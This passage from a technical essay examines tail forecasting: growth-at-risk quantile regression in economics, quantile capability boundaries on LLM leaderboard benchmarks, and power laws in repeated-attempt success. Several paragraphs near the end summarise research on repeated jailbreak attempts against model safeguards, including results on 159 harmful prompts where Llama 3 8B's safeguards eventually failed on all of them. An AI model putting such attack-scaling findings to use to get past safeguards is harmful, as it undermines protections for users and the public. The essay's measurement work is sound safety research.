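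| Quantile | Expected number above it, out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 is above it | Models needed to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 69 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 149 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 13% | 390 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 792 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | About 8,000 |

Smaller errors take much more data to detect. Detecting an increase from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400 models. Detecting a doubling separately in each of four ranges of compute would take 390 models per range.

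These figures assume independent models. If models come in families of m, and exceedances within a family have a correlation of r, the required number of models grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which raises the required number from 390 to about 1,100.

### Growth at risk

Economists faced the same problem after the financial crisis of 2008. Standard forecasts gave a central value for GDP growth, but central banks wanted to know how bad a downturn could be. The International Monetary Fund and other institutions adopted a measure called "growth at risk", which is the 0.05 quantile of predicted growth.

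The best-known study is by Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2019. They fitted quantile regressions to US data that began in 1973:

Q_τ(growth over the next h quarters) = α_τ + β_τ · current growth + γ_τ · financial conditions

They looked one and four quarters ahead. They measured financial conditions with an index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that combines 105 indicators, including some for debt and equity markets. Higher values mean tighter credit. To get a full distribution, they fitted the four parameters of a skewed t distribution to the estimated 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95 quantiles in each quarter.

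The lower quantiles of growth fell sharply when credit tightened, while the upper quantiles hardly changed. Current growth helped predict the median but added little information about the tails.

For the out-of-sample test, Adrian and colleagues used data up to the end of 1992 to forecast growth in 1993, then added one quarter at a time until the end of 2015. The quantiles were almost identical to those from the full sample, even though the data behind the early estimates included no event like the 2008 crisis. Including the financial index often raised the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and rarely lowered it. Adrian and colleagues describe the forecasts as "well calibrated and sharp" in *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), their summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

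The evidence for calibration is limited because the test covers only about 92 quarters. Over that period, the outcome should fall below a correct 0.05 quantile four or five times. If the quarters were independent, one to nine such outcomes would be unsurprising, a rate of 1% to 10%. Forecasts with and without the financial index both passed the calibration check in the lower tail and failed it near the centre, so the case for the index depends on its better density scores.

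The test also used revised data that forecasters did not have at the time. Amburgey and McCracken (2022), in *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth*, reconstructed earlier versions of the index to avoid this look-ahead bias. However, Cho and Rho (2023) reproduced the original results of Adrian and colleagues and found them robust.

### Can anything beyond the mean be predicted?

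In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They summarised a large set of US economic data in two indexes. A global factor captured movements common to all the variables, and a financial factor captured movements common to the financial variables but unrelated to the global factor. They then applied Adrian and colleagues' method with three sets of inputs: current growth alone, current growth with the global factor, and current growth with both factors.

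The forecasts ran from 1984 to 2019. None of the three versions gave a useful warning of the 2008 recession. Adding the financial factor made almost no difference to the density scores for forecasts one quarter ahead, and gave a very small and inconsistent advantage for those four quarters ahead.

A second analysis tested how precisely the data could determine each feature of the distribution. It used a skewed t distribution whose location, scale and asymmetry could change with the inputs, much like a GAMLSS model. Even with the whole sample from 1975 to 2019 and the assumption that the model was correct, only the movement of the mean was clear. The estimated standard deviation varied, but it was most uncertain in the quarters when it seemed to change most. Estimates of how skewness and tail weight changed were even less precise.

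The probability of a recession still varied a great deal over time, almost entirely because the mean moved. Expected shortfall, the average growth rate in the worst 5% of cases, also rose and fell, but its distance below the mean stayed almost constant. A central forecast with a fixed error band would have captured most of this variation in risk.

To include more crises, they extended the analysis to 13 countries, with up to 34 predictors per country. These countries had 99 country-years of banking crisis from 1980 to 2016. They still found no reliable predictor of volatility. The spread between long- and short-term interest rates seemed to matter in just over half the countries, but no other variable did in more than five. Growth was skewed in most countries, but the direction varied. They could not tie changes in skewness to particular variables.

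Mark Gertler, one of two economists who published comments alongside the paper, agreed that financial variables added very little to forecasts, but pointed out that the United States had experienced only one major financial crisis since the Second World War. He also showed that even a real warning sign would mostly give false alarms, because crises in a historical sample followed 4.9% of credit booms, compared with 2.8% of other periods.

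Nellie Liang objected to the design because the global factor already included financial variables, so the test counted only the financial information left over. Liang instead used an index of real activity with no financial data, and removed its overlap with the Chicago index. Tighter credit still lowered the 0.05 quantile of growth by significantly more than the median, but this was a relationship in the full sample, not a test of forecasts. In the discussion afterward, Reichlin said that an earlier study using the same data as Adrian and colleagues had also found little ability to forecast growth out of sample.

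Liang also argued that recessions are the periods that matter most, so imprecise estimates are a reason to do more research rather than give up. That is a reasonable argument for further work, but the existing estimates are still imprecise.

### Simpler models of changing risk

Even if the tail changes in predictable ways, separate regressions for each quantile may not be the best way to model it. Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared quantile regression with GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility, in out-of-sample forecasts for 24 countries. The simplest common version, GARCH(1,1), updates the variance as follows:

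σ²ₜ = ω + a·ε²ₜ₋₁ + b·σ²ₜ₋₁

Here εₜ₋₁ is the latest forecast error and σ²ₜ₋₁ is the previous variance. A large error in either direction widens the next forecast on both sides, and a run of small errors gradually narrows it. This version uses only the past behaviour of the series being forecast, without a financial index.

The two approaches performed similarly. Brownlees and Souza found that standard volatility models such as GARCH(1,1) were, if anything, more accurate. This is evidence against needing a separate set of coefficients at each quantile, but not against letting the spread change.

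Adrian and colleagues had found something similar in their own data. They fitted a normal distribution whose mean and log variance were both linear functions of current growth and financial conditions, which is the basic location-scale model with two inputs. This model reproduced the volatile lower tail and the stable upper one, and its out-of-sample scores were only slightly lower than those of quantile regression. It has six coefficients, compared with twelve for quantile regressions at four levels.

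A symmetric distribution can produce this pattern because changes in the mean and spread can cancel on one side. Suppose growth is normally distributed, and tighter credit lowers its mean by 1 point and raises its standard deviation by 0.6 points. The 0.95 quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so it changes by −1 + 0.99, or almost nothing. The 0.05 quantile changes by −1 − 0.99, or about −2 points.

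One tail moving more than the other doesn't prove that the distribution is skewed. In *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020) point out that earlier papers often discuss asymmetric distributions but present evidence about how much downside risk varies. They examine whether models with changing volatility can capture the same risks.

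The studies reach different conclusions about where information on volatility comes from. Adrian and colleagues added GARCH terms to their normal model and found that the financial and economic inputs made those terms unnecessary. Their data came from the United States, which has an unusually rich financial index, so the result may not extend to the 24 countries that Brownlees and Souza studied.

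More recent work reports gains from refined quantile methods. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) introduces a method whose out-of-sample coverage was close to the stated level and better than that of the existing approach. Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026) built financial indexes to track the quantiles of future US growth, and found that these produced considerably better density forecasts than competing models did. Credit and risk indicators were more informative about the lower tail, while leverage was more closely related to the median.

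Extra predictors are useful only with strong restrictions. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of whether the Federal Reserve's deliberations help to predict growth, uses a benchmark with 123 predictors and a few hundred quarters of data. According to the paper, ordinary quantile regression would fit such a sample closely but fail to forecast. The paper therefore adds a penalty that shrinks most coefficients towards zero. With a large enough penalty, the model becomes the original regression on current growth and financial conditions.

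### What carries over to AI

Small samples are a problem in economics too. Detecting a doubled rate of misses at the 0.05 quantile takes about 149 independent quarters, or 37 years, and few of these studies have a test period that long. Forecasts for overlapping years contain even less independent information. Recessions also tend to hit many countries at once, so 24 countries provide much less than 24 times the evidence that one country would. The same problem arises in AI when models share a base model.

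Simple baseline forecasts are likely to be hard to beat in AI too. A quantile regression of benchmark scores should at least outperform a mean-based fit with a constant error band and a normal or beta model whose spread changes with compute. The comparison should use a proper scoring rule and test the forecasts on AI models released after those used for fitting. If the simpler location-scale model does equally well, there is good reason to prefer it because its estimates are more precise when data are scarce.

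The economic results are a weaker guide to how large the gain would be for AI. A country has only one growth rate per quarter, so economists must infer the spread from different periods. AI forecasters can observe hundreds of models with similar compute at about the same time. They may therefore be able to estimate changes in spread that would be too small to detect in GDP data, at least at levels of compute where many developers have released models.

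The centre of the distribution is harder to forecast for AI capabilities than for GDP growth. Economists largely remove the trend in GDP by forecasting its growth rate instead of its level. Growth fluctuates around a fairly stable average, and most new quarters resemble some earlier period. Benchmark scores follow a trend, and the models of greatest concern often have more compute than any in the fitting data. The closest equivalent to forecasting growth rates is to study deviations from a scaling curve, but an error in the extrapolated curve would shift every quantile of the forecast.

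The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is perhaps the best economic example of an event outside the past experience on which forecasts are based. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues ran their models on the data available in early February, March and April 2020. By April, the forecast with financial variables had begun to shift towards lower growth, while the forecast without them had hardly moved. Neither came close to predicting the size of the fall, although both models allowed for skewness and heavy tails.

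## Quantile fits to language model benchmarks

At least two research groups have used quantile regression to forecast language model scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate how the highest scores rise with compute across thousands of released models. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, predict how a single model's scores will change over the rest of its training. Both groups test their forecasts on models left out of the fit, as the economists tested theirs on later quarters of GDP growth. But neither group compares its method with a central curve plus a band taken from the residuals, so neither shows whether quantile regression improves on that baseline.

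### The models and the curve

Zhang and colleagues took about 5,000 existing evaluations from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran every submitted model on the same tests until March 2025. They then evaluated about 2,400 more models in the same way and released the results as the Proteus-2k dataset. For each model, they recorded its scores and the estimated pre-training compute of its base model. Models built on the same base therefore have the same recorded compute, however much post-training each received.

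Their capability boundary is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in log-compute z:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The curve rises from a floor of y₀ to a ceiling of y₀ + L. The slope β sets how quickly it rises, and *a* sets the level of compute at which it rises. The fit constrains β to be at least zero, so the boundary cannot fall as compute increases. The table gives the fitted 0.98 boundary at 10^24 FLOPs, about 1.7 times the compute used for Chinchilla.

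| Benchmark | Main skill tested | Boundary at 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56% |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 54% |
| MUSR | Multistep reasoning over long texts | 54% |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 42% |

These figures are far above the typical score. On MATH Lvl 5, the same curve fitted at the median reaches only 21% at this level of compute. Post-training explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that base models without instruction tuning score well below the boundary on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, but close to it on MMLU-Pro.

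### Forecasts for the next period

To test the boundary, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, and then the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and scored it on the next, which gave three tests per benchmark. They compared the sigmoid with three alternatives:

- a constant, which ignores compute
- bins, which give each range of compute its own constant
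- an I-spline, a more flexible curve that also never falls with compute

The table averages the results over the six benchmarks and three tests. Calibration error is the absolute difference between actual coverage and 98%, measured within ranges of compute and then averaged.

| Boundary | Pinball loss, fitting period | Pinball loss, later period | Calibration error, fitting period | Calibration error, later period |
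|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Bins | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| I-spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Compute helps predict the upper tail. In the later period, the sigmoid's pinball loss was 21% lower than the constant's. The shape of the curve hardly mattered, since the sigmoid's loss was only 1.4% lower than the bins' and tied with the I-spline's. The sigmoid's loss was 21% higher in the later period than in the fitting period. Some of that increase may be because later models are more varied, but the change between periods matters more than the choice between these curves.

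The calibration errors are harder to interpret, because small samples alone produce errors of this size. A perfect 0.98 quantile would have an average absolute error of 2.2 percentage points with 30 independent models in a range of compute, and 1.1 points with 100. The gap between 2.2% for the sigmoid and 2.4% for the I-spline is therefore weak evidence that either is better calibrated.

### A boundary above the 0.98 quantile

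The pinball loss has a sharp corner where the prediction equals the outcome, which makes it awkward to minimise. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. With u = y − q, the difference between a model's score and the boundary, their loss is

ℓ(u) = (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κu)) − (1 − τ)u

The fit uses τ = 0.98 and κ = 50, with a small penalty for numerical stability. The smooth and sharp versions are reportedly visually indistinguishable except near u = 0, but that region matters most because the top models are close to the boundary.

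At a single level of compute, and leaving out the penalty, the best boundary q satisfies

average of σ(κ(yᵢ − q)) = 1 − τ = 0.02

With the sharp loss, each model above the boundary would count as 1 and each model below it as 0, so 2% of models would be above it. With κ at 50, a model exactly on the boundary counts as 0.5, one 2 points below it as 0.27, and one 5 points below it as 0.08. These partial counts make up some of the 2%, which pushes the boundary up.

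The size of the shift depends on how much the scores vary. The smoothed fit gives the 0.98 quantile of the scores after adding noise from a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The table shows the effect for normally distributed scores.

| Standard deviation of scores | True 0.98 quantile, above the mean | Smoothed boundary, above the mean | Share of models above the smoothed boundary |
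|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6.2 points | 9.8 points | 0.05% |
| 5 points | 10.3 points | 12.8 points | 0.5% |
| 10 points | 20.5 points | 21.9 points | 1.4% |

The published results show the same pattern. The sigmoid's calibration error in its own fitting periods is 1.84 points, close to the 2 points that a curve above every model would have. Calculated with the released data and code, the share of models above the boundary in the fitting periods ranges from about 0.1% for GPQA to 1.4% for MATH Lvl 5 across all six benchmarks. The boundary is therefore closer to a 0.995 quantile or higher for most of the benchmarks.

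Zhang and colleagues tested other values of κ, from 20 to 1,000, on BBH and MATH Lvl 5. They found κ had only a mild effect on later-period loss and absolute coverage error once it was moderately large. But absolute coverage error cannot distinguish a boundary that no model exceeds from one that 4% of models exceed, since their coverages, 100% and 96%, are both 2 points from the 98% target.

A boundary that is slightly too high does little harm to a safety evaluator who wants a cautious upper limit. It is more of a problem for someone who needs a probability, because a score at the boundary would appear to have a 2% chance of being exceeded when the real chance might be 0.5%. A developer using the boundary as a target would also underestimate how hard it is to reach.

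### How strong is the evidence for stability?

Zhang and colleagues call the boundary stable on BBH, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro because its coverage in the next period stayed within 2 points of 98%. That margin is wide for a tail forecast, since at 96% coverage, 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice the intended share. Coverage also cannot go above 100%, so a boundary that is too high always passes the test, even if it is set at a score of 100% on every benchmark.

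On these four benchmarks, the boundary erred on the high side. According to the released data and code, between 0.4% and 0.8% of later models scored above it, depending on the benchmark. About 2% should score above an accurate 0.98 quantile. The results therefore support the claim that the boundary was a reliable upper limit for the next quarter, but not that it was an accurate 0.98 quantile.

The tests were also fairly easy because the forecasts looked only one quarter ahead and covered only the range of compute that the two periods had in common. Zhang and colleagues restricted the range to avoid extrapolation, but this left out any later model with more compute than all the earlier ones, and the largest new models are often the ones that matter most for risk.

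Many of the later models were built on base models that earlier models had already used. For each period, Zhang and colleagues list the base models used by at least ten leaderboard models. In the first period, the list covers 436 models built on ten bases, and 299 of them used either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. Since compute depends only on the base, most of the data for the four-parameter curve came from about ten levels of compute. In early 2025, more than 80% of the listed models used a base that was also on the previous quarter's list. The tests therefore mainly show how well the boundary holds for new post-training of existing bases, and they provide much less evidence about new bases.

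Shared bases also reduce the amount of independent evidence. The list for the second period covers 357 models on nine bases, or about 40 per base. If exceedances within a base had a correlation of 0.1, those 357 models would provide about as much information as 73 independent ones, fewer than the 390 needed to detect a doubling of the exceedance rate.

Results from an earlier version of the leaderboard, which used different benchmarks, were less stable. Zhang and colleagues found large gains between the first two periods on several of these benchmarks, including GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. By the third period all the benchmarks were saturated, and only MMLU still showed a clear benefit from compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks were too old or that test questions had leaked into training data.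 Stable results on one set of tests over a few quarters are therefore weak evidence of how results on other tests will change.

### The moving boundary in mathematics

On MATH Lvl 5, later models repeatedly exceeded the boundary. Based on the released data and code, an average of about 5% of models scored above it in the next period, compared with 1.4% in the fitting periods. Too many models also exceeded the boundary on IFEval, but mainly in the earliest test.

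Zhang and colleagues measured the longer-term change with a second model, which uses the number of parameters instead of compute and adds the release date. For a benchmark's 0.98 quantile q, it is

log(q/(1 − q)) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θx·g(t)

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g(t) is 0 before a cutoff date and 1 after it. The effect of size therefore changes from β to β + θ at the cutoff. They fitted this model to the leaderboard data and their newer evaluations, which run to March 2026.

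| Benchmark | Effect of size, early | Effect of size, late | Boundary at 13 billion parameters, earliest date | Boundary at 13 billion parameters, latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Lvl 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.47 | 15% | 52% |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the boundary on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% to 94%, about a 500-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer. At the late-period effect of size, achieving the same increase through size alone would require more than a thousand times as many parameters. No plausible description of the scatter around the early boundary would have covered a shift this large, and a 0.999 quantile fitted to the early data would almost certainly have failed too.

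The boundary for MMLU-Pro also more than tripled, although MMLU-Pro was one of the four stable benchmarks in the quarterly tests. One likely reason is that compute depends on the amount of training text as well as model size, so a 13-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text uses ten times the compute. A boundary can therefore rise at a fixed model size even if it doesn't change at a fixed level of compute. The quarterly tests also covered a much shorter period, and slow changes can add up over a longer one.

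The rise in mathematics may be due to better post-training, to some models having trained on the test questions, or to newer models using more compute when answering, which the number of parameters doesn't show. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which studies differences between developers using the same leaderboard, excludes reasoning models. Its data do not record the compute these models use while reasoning, so comparisons with other models would be biased.

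Zhang and colleagues checked whether questions from a different mathematics test, the 2025 AIME competition, had leaked into training data after publication. If they had, newer models should do better on that test than their scores on an older one, MATH-500, would predict. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This result doesn't rule out modest leakage, and the check didn't cover MATH Lvl 5 questions.

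### Models outside the leaderboard

Proteus-2k provides a second test, on models that the leaderboard never included. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, lists about 2,450 rows. Zhang and colleagues chose popular models that worked with the leaderboard's testing software, and added recent releases from well-known laboratories by hand. The models date from April 2024 to March 2026, so some appeared a year after the leaderboard closed.

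They report that the leaderboard boundary remained above the best observed scores, with exceptions mainly on MATH Lvl 5, where the boundary advanced mostly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at lower compute. About 48 of the 2,400 models should exceed a correct 0.98 quantile, so a boundary that almost none of them exceed is too high for this group, although it would be a success as an estimate of the maximum. The smoothing probably explains part of this. The choice of models may explain some of the rest, since popular models are not necessarily the ones that developers tuned hardest for these tests.

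Evaluating thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to choose a smaller sample. It selects models at the compute levels that should most reduce the curve's average uncertainty, and favours an even spread across the compute range. Assuming that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters, the method recovered nearly the same boundary with about 20% of the full budget, and with only 5% for GPQA and MUSR. Small models use less of the budget, so 5% of it can cover much more than 5% of the models. The result also fits the idea that models with a shared base provide overlapping information.

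### Predicting the rest of a training run

NeuNeu, a system by Hu and colleagues, takes the first 20% of a training run and uses quantile regression to predict the model's accuracy on each benchmark at later checkpoints. Its quantiles describe uncertainty about how one run will continue, whereas the capability boundary describes differences between finished models.

NeuNeu is a neural network with 19.5 million parameters. It takes two kinds of input:

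- the model's accuracy at each earlier checkpoint, with the amount of compute between checkpoints
- the probabilities that the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of validation text

Hu and colleagues trained a model to predict the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles of future accuracy by minimising the sum of the pinball losses at these five levels. The training data came from 144 language model runs, one for each combination of six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training datasets. Each run has results on 66 tasks, giving 9,504 accuracy curves.

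NeuNeu was tested on 18 other runs. Six used a new random seed, six used a training dataset that NeuNeu had not seen, and six came from other model families with up to 12 billion parameters. Using the median as its central forecast, NeuNeu had a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual logistic scaling law. It also correctly predicted which of two runs would end with higher accuracy in 76.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

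The logistic law uses an S-shaped curve, fitted separately for each task, to convert average validation loss into accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, but no accuracy results from the run being predicted. NeuNeu was given the first fifth of those results. The logistic law's error was about four times as large on model families unlike those in the training data as on a new seed.

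A version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities achieved about 90% of the full model's reduction in error, which implies an error of roughly 2.15 points. Most of the gain therefore came from using a flexible network with the run's own earlier accuracies, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of the accuracies.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of quantile regression, because every version of the network predicts quantiles and the logistic law gives no interval. A network trained only to minimise absolute error would also estimate the median, and might be just as accurate. A fairer test would be to train the same network to give a single central forecast, add a band based on its errors in other runs, and compare its pinball loss with that of the quantile network.

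NeuNeu's intervals were reasonably well calibrated overall, with 77.6% of outcomes falling between its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, close to the intended 80%. But overall coverage can hide errors on one side. If 8% of outcomes were below the interval and 14.4% above it, coverage would still be 77.6%, but outcomes above the interval would be almost one and a half times as common as the intended 10%. The highest quantile is also only 0.9, so the results don't directly test forecasts of outcomes with a chance of 2% or less. Since all the outcomes come from 18 runs, they are far from independent.

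### Related tests

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the value of the quantile method in an experiment on artificial data. They fitted one sigmoid by least squares and another with the smoothed pinball loss, and only the second followed the upper edge of the data. The two penalties are designed to produce this result. The experiment did not include the error band that a forecaster would add to the least-squares curve to predict the tail.

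Other researchers have studied parts of the problem:

- *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* fits a straight line to the logarithm of a model's error rate against the logarithm of its compute, with adjustments for developer and date. This is a mean-based fit to leaderboard scores.
- *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tests forecasts on the same six benchmarks. It fits a sigmoid only to models that no model with a lower input value, such as less compute, outscores. The result is a curve through record scores, which depends on how many models developers have released.
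- Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use beta distributions for scores on 12 leaderboard benchmarks and calculate prediction intervals.
- *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) builds 90% prediction bands from the errors of fitted curves, but for loss instead of benchmark scores.

The model from Cai and colleagues is the most complete alternative to quantile regression. It gives each family of models a set of hidden abilities:

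θ = α + βᵀx

Here x contains the model's size and number of training tokens, and α is an adjustment shared by the whole family. This adjustment accounts for some of the similarity between related models, which the capability boundary does not account for. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises from the level of random guessing towards 100% as its abilities increase. However, the precision of the beta distribution is constant for each benchmark, regardless of compute.

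*Practical Scaling Laws* uses conformal prediction, which sets the edges of the band using quantiles of the prediction errors on cases left out of the fit. The band can be asymmetric and needs no named distribution. But it has the right coverage only if the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information. *Practical Scaling Laws* therefore takes its errors from predictions that extrapolate in the same direction as the final forecast. Quantile regression should have to outperform this kind of baseline.

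### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published study that compares a direct quantile fit with a central curve plus pooled residuals on the same later models. The data for one already exist. A researcher could fit three versions of the 0.98 boundary to each period of the leaderboard:

1. A direct fit, which minimises the sharp pinball loss for a sigmoid in log-compute.
2. A constant band, which fits the same form of sigmoid to the median and then adds the 0.98 quantile of all its residuals.
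3. A changing band, which also fits the median but lets the spread of the residuals vary with log-compute before adding the quantile.

The second version is the strongest form of the mean-based fit. It uses the actual quantile of the residuals instead of 2.05 standard deviations, so a skewed distribution does not put it at a disadvantage. The researcher should also repeat it with scores converted to log-odds to keep the band from going above 100%.

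To illustrate what the test could detect, suppose there are equal numbers of low-compute and high-compute models, and their scores are normally distributed around a correct central curve with standard deviations of 5 and 9 points, respectively.

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| True 0.98 quantile, above the centre | 10.3 points | 18.5 points |
| Constant band, above the centre | 15.8 points | 15.8 points |
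| Models above the constant band | 0.1% | 4% |

The constant band has exactly 98% coverage overall, but twice the intended number of high-compute models exceed it. Its average pinball loss is about 15% higher than that of the correct quantiles. This is somewhat less than the sigmoid's 21% increase from one period to the next, so a real improvement in the tail could be hard to see if the whole distribution is also moving.

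A fair comparison would score all three versions with the same sharp pinball loss and report, for each range of compute, the share of models above each boundary. Some tests should leave out every model built on a given base, so that no version can rely on earlier models from that base. The researcher should also estimate uncertainty by resampling whole bases rather than individual models.

After scoring the original forecasts, the researcher could separate errors in the tail from errors in the central curve by doing two refits on the later period. The first would update only the curve and keep the earlier band, and the second would update only the band and keep the earlier curve. Neither would be a real forecast, since both use later data. If updating the curve removed most of the extra loss, the main problem would be change over time. If updating the band removed most of it, a better model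 of the spread and shape would help more.

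## Success rates across problems and repeated attempts

Researchers have directly compared a fitted distribution with a fitted curve for forecasting how many problems a single model will solve if it can try each one many times. For this one model, the distribution is across the problems in a test.

### From one problem to a whole test

Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The expected share of the test still unsolved is the average over all problems:

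R(k) = E[(1 − p)^k] = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

Here f is the density of p across problems. Researchers usually report 1 − R(k), the share of problems with at least one success, as pass@k.

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to zero unless p is about 1/k or less, and for such small p it is almost equal to e^(−kp). Only the hardest problems therefore matter. Suppose their density is f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) for some positive b. Substituting u = kp gives

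R(k) ≈ ∫₀^∞ C(u/k)^(b−1) e^(−u) du/k = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where the gamma function Γ(b) is a constant that does not depend on k. The unsolved share follows a power law even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. A smaller b means more problems that are nearly impossible, and a slower decline. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

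The result depends on some problems having p arbitrarily close to 0. If every problem's chance of success is above some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually declines exponentially. If some problems are impossible, it levels off at the share of impossible problems.

### Two tests with the same average

Suppose a model solves 10% of problems on the first attempt in each of two tests. In the first test, every problem has p = 0.1. In the second, p follows a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution, which also has a mean of 0.1. For a Beta(α, β) distribution, the unsolved share is

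R(k) = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + k)]

and the exponent b equals α.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, every p = 0.1 | Unsolved, p from Beta(0.2, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 27% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | 17% |

In the second test, about 29% of problems have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being solved on each attempt. Halving the share of problems left unsolved takes about 32 times as many attempts. The average success rate does not show this difference.

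The difference would also disappear if the model tried a new, randomly chosen problem each time. The chance of 100 failures in a row would then be 0.9^100, or 0.003%, in both tests. The slow decline in the last column applies to a malicious user who needs one particular task done, but not to a user who would be satisfied with any of many tasks.

### The source of the power law

Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that, when language models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems, the average success rate followed

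−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated attempts to get past models' safeguards. When the success rate is close to 100%, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the unsolved share, so the pattern is the power law derived above.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the origin of the power law by proving that a density proportional to p^(b−1) near zero produces one with exponent b at large k. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, including that no problem is impossible. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) later rederived the first result with the same substitution.

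They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems with the Pythia models, and on 159 harmful prompts with several commercial models and Llama 3 8B. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially as attempts increased, and the distribution of single-attempt success rates generally had the long left tail that the theory requires. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose safeguards failed on every prompt within the limit of 10,000 attempts. It had no group of extremely resistant prompts, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

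The theorems apply at very large k, and some of the data do not extend that far. The fitted values imply that after 10,000 attempts per problem, the largest Pythia model had solved about 87% of the problems but the smallest only about 26%. The smallest model's exponent therefore describes the observed curve but may not hold at larger k. *DecompRL* (2026) derives the distribution of problem difficulty that the formula implies over its whole range, treating a problem with success probability p as one that takes about 1/p attempts. Difficulty, measured as −log p, then follows a Gumbel distribution, which is standard in extreme value theory.

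*Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026), which studies models that recover source code from compiled programs, offers some further support. Functions with a low chance of success were solved with some seeds but not others, while the total number solved changed relatively little. This fits the theory, but many other distributions with some difficult problems would produce the same variation in which functions are solved.

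### Fitting the distribution instead of the curve

The usual way to forecast success at large k is to calculate pass@k at several smaller values, plot its negative logarithm against k on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line by least squares. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a distributional estimator instead:

1. Count the successes on each problem.
2. Fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, such as a beta distribution rescaled to have a maximum below 1.
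3. Use the fitted distribution to calculate pass@k at any k and find the exponent b.

The main difficulty is that many problems have no successes. If all 100 attempts at a problem fail, its success rate p could be 0.005 or 0.00001. The estimator groups such problems and fits a distribution that puts about the right share of problems in the lowest range, without estimating p for each one.

The two methods gave similar exponents on all the available real data, especially for mathematics. They agreed less closely on the harmful prompts, perhaps because attempts on each prompt stopped after the first success and came in batches of 60, so they were not fully independent.

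The distributional estimator's advantage appeared when data were scarce. Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known exponent and gave both methods subsets with fewer problems and fewer attempts. The distributional estimator's relative error was about a tenth of the least-squares error, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

For example, in the Beta(0.2, 1.8) test, 43% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 17% after 10,000. A forecaster extrapolating from the 43% would predict 11% at 10,000 attempts if the exponent were 50% too high, and 16% if it were 5% too high.

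This is the most direct evidence so far that fitting a distribution can beat fitting a curve, because both methods used the same data to estimate the same known quantity. The tests of quantile regression on benchmark scores had no such comparison. The curve is an average over the distribution, and it mostly reflects the easier problems at small k but depends on the hardest ones at large k. Fitting the distribution has an advantage because the counts for individual problems contain information about the hardest problems that the average discards.

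### Corrections to the estimator

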